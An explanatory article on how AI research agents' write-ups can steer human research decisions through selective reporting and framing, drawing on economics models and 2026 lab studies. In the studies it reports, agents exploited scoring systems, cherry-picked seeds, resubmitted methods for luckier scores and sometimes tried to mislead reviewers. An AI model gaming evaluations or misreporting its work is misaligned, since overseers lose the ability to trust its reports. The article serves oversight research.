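# How AI agents' research summaries shape what humans see, and how to check them

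## Humans set the agenda, AI agents run the experiments

In machine-learning research, people increasingly choose the question and leave the experiment to an AI agent, a language model that can write code, run programs and act on the results over many steps without a person directing each one. The agent works out the details, runs the experiment and writes a summary, which a person then uses to decide what to study, fund or adopt next. Whether the summary is a paragraph or a full paper, it always contains far less than the agent did and saw. What the agent leaves out, and how it words the rest, can therefore influence the decision, even if nobody intended that.

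### How the work is divided

The agenda-setter is the person or group who reads the summary and decides what happens next. The executor is the AI agent that designs the details of the experiments, runs them and writes them up.

Suppose an agenda-setter asks whether a certain change to training makes a small model less likely to deceive its users. The executor has to turn that question into runs, each of which is one execution of an experiment with its own settings and random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting parameter values and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed shifts the score somewhat, for reasons unrelated to the question, so researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds and look at how far the scores spread.

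Researchers split the data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose between settings. They save the test set for the final measurement, and nobody should use it to choose anything, because a version chosen for its test score will usually look better on that test than on fresh questions.

A finished experiment leaves behind a log, raw outputs and a report. The log is a step-by-step record of what the executor did, including commands, code changes, failed runs and any written reasoning. The raw outputs are the files the experiment produced, such as the model's answers and its score on each question, before anyone summarised them. The report is the text the agenda-setter reads. The executor usually writes it, and the agenda-setter may never open the log or the raw outputs.

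### How much research agents now do

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that its people still choose what the research should aim at and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

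In November, OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. From March to October, the estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may have come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026). The rates also differ widely by kind of work. The table adds August to October figures for broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

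| Kind of work | Estimated success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | OpenAI |

The rows mix broad categories with single tasks, so the comparison is rough. The rates for analysis and communication matter most to someone who receives reports, because reports come from that work. Agents do better at it than at building the infrastructure for experiments. But these rates measure task completion, and an agent can complete a write-up while leaving out something the reader needed. It is also unclear how to score such a task. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success, and only on tasks for which it could find a ground-truth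 outcome. If the November figures rest on the same method, we may learn little from them about write-ups whose omissions nobody discovered.

OpenAI's own researchers are concerned about the quality of agents' work. Assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, as TechRadar noted, and agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. According to Infobae, some researchers complained of "AI slop" that someone has to review closely before scaling it up.

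Reviewing agents' work closely takes time, and the amount of work is growing quickly. In October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May. At peak times, two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once. Someone running four agents will know most of what the agents did only from what the agents write.

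The division between setting the agenda and carrying it out is also less clear than it was. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

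In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a set of public metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of them is how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Anthropic rated its own work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI "collaborates" when it does large chunks of work under close human direction, and "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

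The 26% is a prototype measurement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based it on internal work records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Comparing the figure with OpenAI's success rates would be unwise because OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them, while Anthropic estimated the share of all its AI R&D work that AI mostly carries out.

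Anthropic's figures also suggest how little of this activity people can inspect directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated system checks their actions before execution, and another reviews them afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Raj wrote that about 50 of those go on to a human. These are safety checks, and researchers also look at the work of their own agents, but an organisation on that scale could not be run by reading logs.

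The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks looking into Anthropic's research. METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as research assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The article also gives METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People and AI divide work in a similar way outside the labs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The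 more expertise a person had, the more work Claude did per instruction.

The report is the part of the agent's work that humans use to make their next "what" decision. Writing it looks like a "how" decision because it comes at the end of the job, after the interesting choices seem to be over, and handing it to the agent saves time.

### An experiment with 60 runs

In a hypothetical example, an agenda-setter asks an agent to test three training changes, A, B and C, each intended to make a small model less deceptive. The agent trains the model under each change with 20 different seeds, for a total of 60 runs, and scores every run on four test sets, producing 240 scores. A score is the percentage of questions the model answers honestly. The agent compares each score with the unchanged model's average, which earlier work has measured precisely.

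These scores vary by chance between runs that differ only in their random seed. On each test set, this variation has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which means that about two-thirds of runs score within 0.8 points of the average if the scores follow the usual bell curve.

None of the three changes works. With enough seeds, the average score under A, B or C would settle at its value before the change. In six of the 60 runs, the agent used a truncated test file that contained only some of the questions.

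The agenda-setter receives a one-page summary in which the agent recommends change B and reports a gain of about 1.5 points. The agent did not make the number up, but change B does nothing. The agenda-setter will probably spend the next round of computing time training a larger model with change B. That would waste money, and worse, the lab might also believe that its larger model is less deceptive than it is.

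### Runs, anomalies and words

Whoever writes up an experiment has to choose which runs to report, which anomalies to mention and which words to use. Most of the time, they make these choices without meaning to mislead.

The 240 scores will not fit comfortably on a page, so the agent must condense them. If it averages all 20 seeds for each change, what it leaves out does not depend on how the results came out. Selective reporting means leaving out results because of what they show. An agent might do this because it has learned that people reward good news, or because a striking result seems more worth mentioning than a dull one. The agenda-setter cannot tell from the page alone whether the agent reported selectively.

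An anomaly is an event that should change how someone reads a result, such as a crash, an impossible score, a departure from the plan or a contrary finding. The truncated test file is an example. Agents also meet small faults constantly, but most don't affect the answer, and a report that listed every warning would be useless. The executor has to judge which faults matter, and the agenda-setter sees only the ones the executor reports.

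Even when every number is right, the writer still has to choose the words. "Change B reduces deception" and "change B may deserve a second look" could both be headlines for the same figure, but they would lead to quite different budgets. Framing is the choice of headline, comparison, emphasis and hedging for correctly stated results.

These choices are hard to detect because a reader cannot see what was left out. A careful reader can catch an error on the page, such as a claim that three changes with 20 seeds each make 50 runs. But a page that draws on only a handful of the 60 runs can look exactly like one that draws on all of them, and it may well read better because it has fewer awkward results to explain. Readers can at least judge the wording, though they cannot see the more cautious sentence the agent could have written.

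A reader can notice that something is missing from a report only if they know from another source that it should be there. An agenda-setter who knew that the agent had done 60 runs could count the runs in the report and ask about any that were left out. But the agent designed the details, so the agenda-setter may not know whether there were six runs or 600. Delegating the design saves the agenda-setter time, but it also leaves them without a list to check the report against.

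Unlike the page recommending change B, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened. Readers still cannot examine the redacted evidence, but they know that it exists and can decide how far to trust conclusions that rest on it.

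## How a report can steer the next research decision

The person who sets the research agenda can still reject the page's recommendation of change B. But the page offers only one option and one figure supporting it, so if they have seen nothing else, they have little to weigh against it. Long before AI agents existed, researchers who study organisations noticed that whoever summarises the evidence makes part of the decision.

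### Formal and real authority

In 1958, James March and Herbert Simon introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from a body of evidence and passing them on without the evidence. They argued that much of the real choice happens at this step, regardless of who has the formal right to decide. They also wrote that people use it "consciously or unconsciously" to gain influence, in a passage that Deimen and Szalay (2015) quote in *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations*.

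In the experiment with 60 runs, the agent absorbs uncertainty when it turns 240 scores into "about 1.5 points". The agenda-setter could have seen from the full set of scores how much results vary from seed to seed, but nobody can work that out from the single figure.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal can always overrule a subordinate. She usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because an alternative that she picked blindly would probably be worse. She approves the proposal, and the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority. Her expected payoff is

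E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of checking

B is what the best project is worth to her. E is the probability that she learns enough to choose for herself, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. If she accepts the subordinate's favourite project, she gets a fraction α of B on average, so α measures how well their interests match.

Being informed is worth (1 − αe)·B more to a principal than being uninformed, where α is how closely her subordinate's interests match hers and e is the chance that the subordinate finds something worth proposing. If α is 0.9, her own knowledge adds 55% of B when e is 0.5, but only 19% when e is 0.9. She should therefore check less as her subordinates become more capable, even if their interests match hers no better than before. This is sensible as long as she is right about α. If α is really 0.6, her own knowledge would add 46% of B when e is 0.9, and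 she may not find out because she has stopped checking.

Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An agenda-setter who first looks at an experiment when the report arrives is in much the same position.

The model also contains an argument against close checking. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects. This probably doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no obvious reason to search less hard because someone audited its last report. If it doesn't, a lab mainly has to weigh the benefits of checking against the time and computing it takes.

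Losing real authority can be harmless. Deimen and Szalay model a car manufacturer whose US division runs a market study while its European division chooses the design. The US division honestly reports its conclusion but not the observations behind it, and the European division adopts the design it recommends. The European division does so willingly because headquarters has chosen what the study measures, and how precisely, so that the recommendation is also right for Europe on average. The result depends on that choice and on the divisions having no known conflict beforehand. An agenda-setter who lets the agent design the details of the experiment gives up much of the control that headquarters uses in this model.

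### When a sceptical reader can force disclosure

Even an uninformed principal has some leverage. Aghion and Tirole point out that if she knows one of the options would do damage, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her evidence that the proposed option isn't the damaging one. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

In one model from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. In equilibrium, this pressure leads the salesman to reveal everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

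Suppose an agent's only evidence about change B is a test on a larger model, and the quality of the result is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent wants the agenda-setter to think as highly of change B as possible. If the agenda-setter took silence to mean an average result, 0.5, the agent would reveal anything above 0.5 and hide the rest. But then silence would mean a result below 0.5, which is 0.25 on average, so an agent with a result of 0.4 would do better to reveal it. Once agents also reveal results between 0.25 and 0.5, silence means 0.125 on average. The argument repeats until only the worst possible result is worth hiding, a process economists call unravelling.

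Unravelling happens only if the reader knows that the evidence exists, understands what the sender wants and can take in everything the sender might reveal. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that every missing observation is no better than the worst one reported. A one-page summary of 240 scores imposes the same kind of limit. An agenda-setter who knows that there were 240 scores can at least discount the few on the page.

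The argument also fails when the agent may be silent because it has no result to report. Perhaps it never ran the test on a larger model, or the run crashed. Milgrom mentioned that the buyer may be unable to verify how much data the salesman has, but he did not explore this. Ronald Dye analysed a similar case in 1985, in which investors don't know whether a manager has any news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so the buyer cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test.

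The size of the effect is simple to calculate. Let q be the chance that the agent has nothing to report, and suppose that the agent cannot prove it. The agent reveals results above some threshold t and hides those below it. Silence then has two possible causes. With probability q there is no result, and the agenda-setter's best guess about quality is ½. With probability (1 − q)·t there is a hidden result, with an average quality of t/2. The agenda-setter's estimate after silence is the weighted average:

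(q·½ + (1 − q)·t·t/2) ÷ (q + (1 − q)·t)

An agent whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between revealing it and staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Solving the equation gives

t = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

| Chance of having nothing to report (q) | The agent hides results below | The agenda-setter hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | never |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% of the time |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% of the time |
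| 25% | 0.33 | 50% of the time |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% of the time |

When q is 0.25, the agent hides every result with a quality below one third. In half of all silences the agent has nothing to report, and in the other half it is hiding a poor result. The agenda-setter assumes a quality of one third in both cases, though the hidden results average only one sixth. In the 1% row, the agent has nothing to report once in a hundred times, but the agenda-setter hears nothing ten times in a hundred, and in nine of those ten cases the agent is hiding a bad result.

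The sceptical agenda-setter is right on average but cannot tell which silences matter. A trusting agenda-setter, who assumes a value of ½ whenever the agent is silent, does worse because the agent then hides everything below ½. If q is 0.25, the true average value when the agent is silent is 0.35.

Scepticism therefore works best when the agenda-setter can make q small, for instance by knowing which tests the agent completed. A rival with the same evidence and the opposite interest could also reveal what the agent leaves out.

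### If nobody intends to mislead

These models assume a sender who knows the evidence, wants the reader to think well of it and stays silent for that reason. An AI agent writing up an experiment may not fit any of these assumptions. Much of the argument still holds, because the agenda-setter's estimate after silence depends on which results the agent leaves out, not on why. If an agent leaves out results below one third because successful write-ups in its training data did the same, the correct estimate is the same as for an agent that chooses that threshold strategically.

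Scepticism doesn't force disclosure when omissions are unintentional. A salesman reveals mediocre facts because he expects the buyer to assume something worse if he stays silent. An agent that omits results out of habit doesn't respond to the reader's suspicion, at least not unless someone tells it about the suspicion or trains it differently. A reader deciding what to research next can discount the agent's reports, but that alone won't make them fuller.

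People also lose information that they are trying to pass on. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and were paid to relay it faithfully in a voice message. Others heard either the original or the relayed version and reported what they believed. Relaying lost 34% of the information about what the forecast predicted and 91% of the information about how reliable it was. After relaying, reliable and unreliable forecasts influenced listeners about equally.

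The speakers had no motive to drop the caveats. They considered reliability as important as the prediction and could recall it when asked, but it did not come to mind while they were talking. More space would not have solved the problem. The longest tenth of the messages were about as long as the originals, yet less than 30% of them mentioned reliability. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both the prediction and its reliability, the gap between the loss of the prediction and the loss of its reliability disappeared.

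The percentages are weak evidence about agents, because a language model with the log in front of it doesn't depend on memory the way these speakers did. The experiment does suggest that the remedy depends on why the sender left out how reliable a result is. If the sender did so deliberately, the reader needs to assume the worst, but if the sender forgot, it may be enough to add a line to the instructions asking for the result's reliability. Adding that line takes almost no effort, so an agenda-setter who doesn't know the cause can do both.

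### Misleading safety assessments without scheming

A misleading report could have especially serious consequences in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over this research and help judge whether the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), the plan could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

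The argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in the real world. Even work that looks clear-cut involves many small judgements, including how to present the results. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

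Combining many results can also mislead, even if each result is correct within its limits. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If the misses are independent, all ten studies miss it about once in a thousand times. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the scheming when it is false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%. A summary that lists ten reassuring studies will look the same in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues note that a lab could ask an agent to pick the few most important studies, which would make the evidence easier to combine. The lab would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which studies are important, which would give the agent more real authority.

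The paper offers an argument and examples, but it doesn't measure how many errors survive human review. Most of its examples involve errors that people caught. This is a minor criticism, because uncaught errors are hard to count, but it leaves open how large the problem is and whether agents' errors are harder to spot than human ones. Research that Anthropic published a month earlier provides some evidence on these points.

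### The April result of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as one trained on correct answers.

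Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat comparisons and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. If the agents' scoreboard had been the only report, whoever set the research agenda could reasonably have concluded that the problem was nearly solved and that the next step was to use the method on a production model.

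Besides reading the agents' scores, the staff applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the staff tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

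The staff also found that some agents had taken shortcuts by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, picking lucky random seeds or using the scoring system to learn things it should not have revealed. The team had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a more general weakness remained. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set, and some of the 0.97 may come from selecting attempts that happened to score well on it.

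In its announcement, Anthropic disclosed the failed production test and the shortcuts alongside the headline figure, and called for people to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put both the success and the production failure in its headline, so even someone skimming the coverage would have seen both.

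The announcement describes the method that Anthropic tried in production as the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder calls it the winning method. The full study lists it as one of the top-performing ideas, with a score of 0.78. The production test is therefore weaker evidence about the 0.97 method than either summary suggests. Nobody had an obvious motive to change the description, and the change if anything makes Anthropic's result look worse.

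The April study partly supports Bowkis and colleagues. The agents didn't need to scheme to produce a score that meant less than it appeared to, and no one could have found the problem from the score alone. But the staff did find the shortcuts. They also reported that they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. Human review worked, at least for this task, but it took people who knew the problem well and looked beyond the score.

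### Fixing the benchmarks in advance

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) responds directly to the argument about hard-to-supervise tasks. In this August study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattering users. The paper calls this work "comparatively safe to automate" because benchmarks specified beforehand, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works.

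The set-up removes several choices that an agent could otherwise make in its report. For each failure, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't make up for no progress on one benchmark by doing well on the others.

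The agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before training. The system reused this text word for word when the score came in, so an agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the outcome. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over to new questions.

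The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The agents also did better on a production-grade model than they had in April. An agent working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 found a training set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score in a simulated behavioural audit to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

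After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals, so we can't always assume that agents mislead unintentionally. Chen and colleagues reported none of the flagged methods. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

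The study shows that a lab that knows what it wants to measure can take much of the discretion out of an agent's report. It does not show, and the authors do not claim, that the benchmarks measure the right thing. They describe their evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in real use and say that the results may not extend to open-ended research. They also thank Bowkis for feedback. The two groups disagree less than the phrase "comparatively safe" might suggest. It is still uncertain how much of alignment research can take this form, and someone still has to judge what a good score implies about a model's safety.

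Fixed benchmarks also don't control what people write about the results. The study compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the abstract says the human ideas did worse. The body of the paper adds that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. It also says the comparison is not direct, because the researchers could not refine their ideas. The abstract calls the human methods "one-shot" but doesn't mention the 150. Anthropic's blog presents the same work under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which adds "reliably" and drops "well-characterized". Someone deciding what to fund from the title and abstract would know less about the limits than the authors do.

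### The comparison with human lab heads

A sceptic might reply that none of this is new, because AI agents are just more junior researchers. Heads of laboratories have always relied on summaries from students and junior colleagues, and most of them don't read the lab notebooks. Aghion and Tirole list the thesis advisor and student among the pairs their model describes, and March and Simon were writing about organisations made up entirely of people.

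Human experience with summaries that inform decisions is not very reassuring. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND review of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The review found that several qualifiers disappeared when the estimate was condensed into an executive summary, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

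In some respects, a lab head may be better off with agents than with human researchers, who usually publish only their successes. Wen and colleagues note that agents record failed ideas and dead ends by default, so what an agent's report leaves out may still be in the record. A lab can also more easily get an agent to follow a fixed template every time or rerun its experiment.

Two differences between agents and junior researchers count against agents: they produce more work, and their mistakes may be more alike. Few lab heads have ever had juniors who produced as much work per senior person as OpenAI's agents now produce per researcher. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, whereas students with different training tend to make somewhat different mistakes. In the April study, agents without separate starting directions quickly settled on a few similar ideas. In the August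 study, 98% of the methods agents proposed for reducing flattery relied on the same basic technique. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which also influences human researchers, and the study did not measure how varied a comparable number of human proposals would have been. Even so, anyone setting a research agenda should be slow to treat agreement between several agents' reports as independent confirmation.

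Lab heads also learn over the years which of their juniors oversell. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, they estimate α for each person and check that person's work accordingly. This works less well with AI agents because the underlying models change so quickly. Anthropic's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the April study and mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 in the August one, so what the staff had learned about the first model's reporting habits only partly applied to the second.

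## Checking which runs were reported

In the 60-run example, the agent reported a gain of about 1.5 points for change B, which has no effect. An agent can get such a figure from real runs by choosing which ones to report. Anyone who knows the number of runs and how much scores vary between seeds can work out how large a gain this choice could produce.

### The best of many equal runs

Suppose an agent runs the same experiment N times, changing only the seed, and reports the highest score. The runs are equally good, so the best one owes its lead entirely to luck. Let Φ(x) be the chance that a single run scores less than x standard deviations above the average. The chance that all N runs do so is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(x)^N. For 20 runs, this reaches one half when x is 1.82, so half the time the best of 20 runs lies more than 1.82 standard deviations above the average. The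 expected lead is slightly larger because the best run is occasionally far ahead. If scores follow the bell curve, it is

∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and the integral covers all values of x. The last column of the table converts the lead into points, using the standard deviation of 0.8 from the example.

| Number of equally good runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | In points |
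|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 1.9 |
| 600 | 3.09 | 2.5 |

The lead grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from 60 runs to 600 adds about as much as going from five to 20. A reader who knows only roughly how many runs there were can therefore still judge how much luck might have contributed, but not if the number could be anywhere from six to 600, because luck alone would add 1.0 points with six runs and 2.5 with 600.

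The 20-run row explains the figures on the page recommending change B. If the agent reports the best of the 20 scores for each test set separately, each of the four figures will be about 1.5 points above the unchanged model's, and so will their average. The four scores will usually come from different runs, so perhaps no single trained model did this well on all four test sets.

If the agent instead picks the single run with the best average across the four test sets, the gain shrinks to about 0.75 points. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation to 0.4 points, and 1.87 × 0.4 is 0.75. But a seed that scores high by chance on one honesty test may well do so on the others, in which case the gain is between 0.75 and 1.5 points. Recommending whichever of the three changes scored best adds a little more, about 0.2 points if the agent also picks the best score on each test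 set.

An agent that averaged the same 20 scores for change B on one test set would instead have reported no change, with a standard error of 0.18 points.

These figures assume that nothing separates the runs except luck. When an agent compares 20 different methods, some may really be better than others, and then only part of the winner's lead is luck. If the true effects of the methods also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that should survive a second measurement is

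τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Half of the lead is real if the methods' true scores vary as much as the noise, and a fifth is real if they vary half as much. An agenda-setter who subtracted the full expected lead from every winning score would therefore discard some real improvements.

Keeping the best of several attempts can also be right. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which measures coding agents repeatedly on a single task, someone who wants one good piece of work can make a few attempts, discard any that broke the rules, and keep the best, but comparing agent set-ups takes tens of runs. The gains also looked larger in the year used for tuning than in a later year. The agenda-setter in the example wants to know whether change B will help a larger model, not to use one of the small ones, so a lucky seed in a small model doesn't help.

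Using 20 seeds per change was reasonable. At the usual 5% significance level, a test with 20 seeds would detect a true gain of 0.5 points over the precisely measured baseline about 80% of the time. Detecting the same difference between two new methods at that rate would take about 40 seeds each. The experiment was well designed, and only the selection made its result misleading.

Selection has the same effect on statistical tests. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a "significant" result one time in 20. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In the example, comparing three changes on four test sets makes 12 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests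 would have to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. Readers can apply it only if they know how many tests the agent ran.

A plausible explanation for a result offers little protection against spurious findings. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes how Claude analysed a dataset of pure noise and produced a "just-so" story for each spurious finding, along with some compelling graphs.

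### Choosing candidates by their test scores

Developers can unintentionally build this kind of selection into a research agent. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Each system tries several versions of an experiment, and a component called the reward function picks the one to develop further or report. The study checked whether the reward function used test scores, which should not influence any selection.

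The researchers gave both systems an invented puzzle, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the answers could not have been in the language models' training data. They took five candidates from the logs of each of 20 projects, each a complete attempt with a plan, code and results. In every set of five, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. The researchers then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa.

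A reward function that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions. Each system chose ten times from every set, making 200 trials per condition.

| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
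| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Agent Laboratory chose the worst candidate 1% of the time with the original scores and 10% of the time once that candidate had the best test score. For The AI Scientist v2, the share rose from 0% to 49%. The systems may differ because Agent Laboratory grades each candidate separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, while The AI Scientist v2 evaluates all five together, which could make the highest test score stand out. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

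The inverted sets are artificial, and a careful human might also hesitate over a candidate that did well in validation and badly on the test, since that pattern often points to a bug. This could explain why both systems moved away from the first candidate, but it poorly explains choosing the fifth, which had the worst training and validation results. The 200 trials also come from only 20 projects, so they are less informative than 200 separate projects would be.

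Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code in this experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model several generations behind current ones, so the percentages for today's agents are likely to differ. But any agent could have the same design weakness. If the component that selects what to report has access to the test scores, it can select by score, and the written report will look the same whether or not it did.

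Luo and colleagues also looked at choices the systems made before they had any results. They asked each system to pick four of 20 benchmarks, which they had secretly ranked by difficulty. When the list gave no earlier scores, The AI Scientist v2 picked fairly evenly across five difficulty groups, with 18% of its choices from the easiest group. When the list included the best previous score on each benchmark, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

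Luo and colleagues found a similar result when they tested how the systems choose metrics. They gave the systems two equally valid accuracy metrics and added errors to the test data that lowered one more than the other. In one ordering, Agent Laboratory reported only the metric listed first in all 20 runs, whether or not it made the results look better. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately picked metrics to look good. Choosing a metric by its position on a list is arbitrary, but it isn't selective reporting, because the choice doesn't depend on the results. An agenda-setter would still want to know about it, since the omitted metric might be the one they care about.

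### The reruns in InnovationEval

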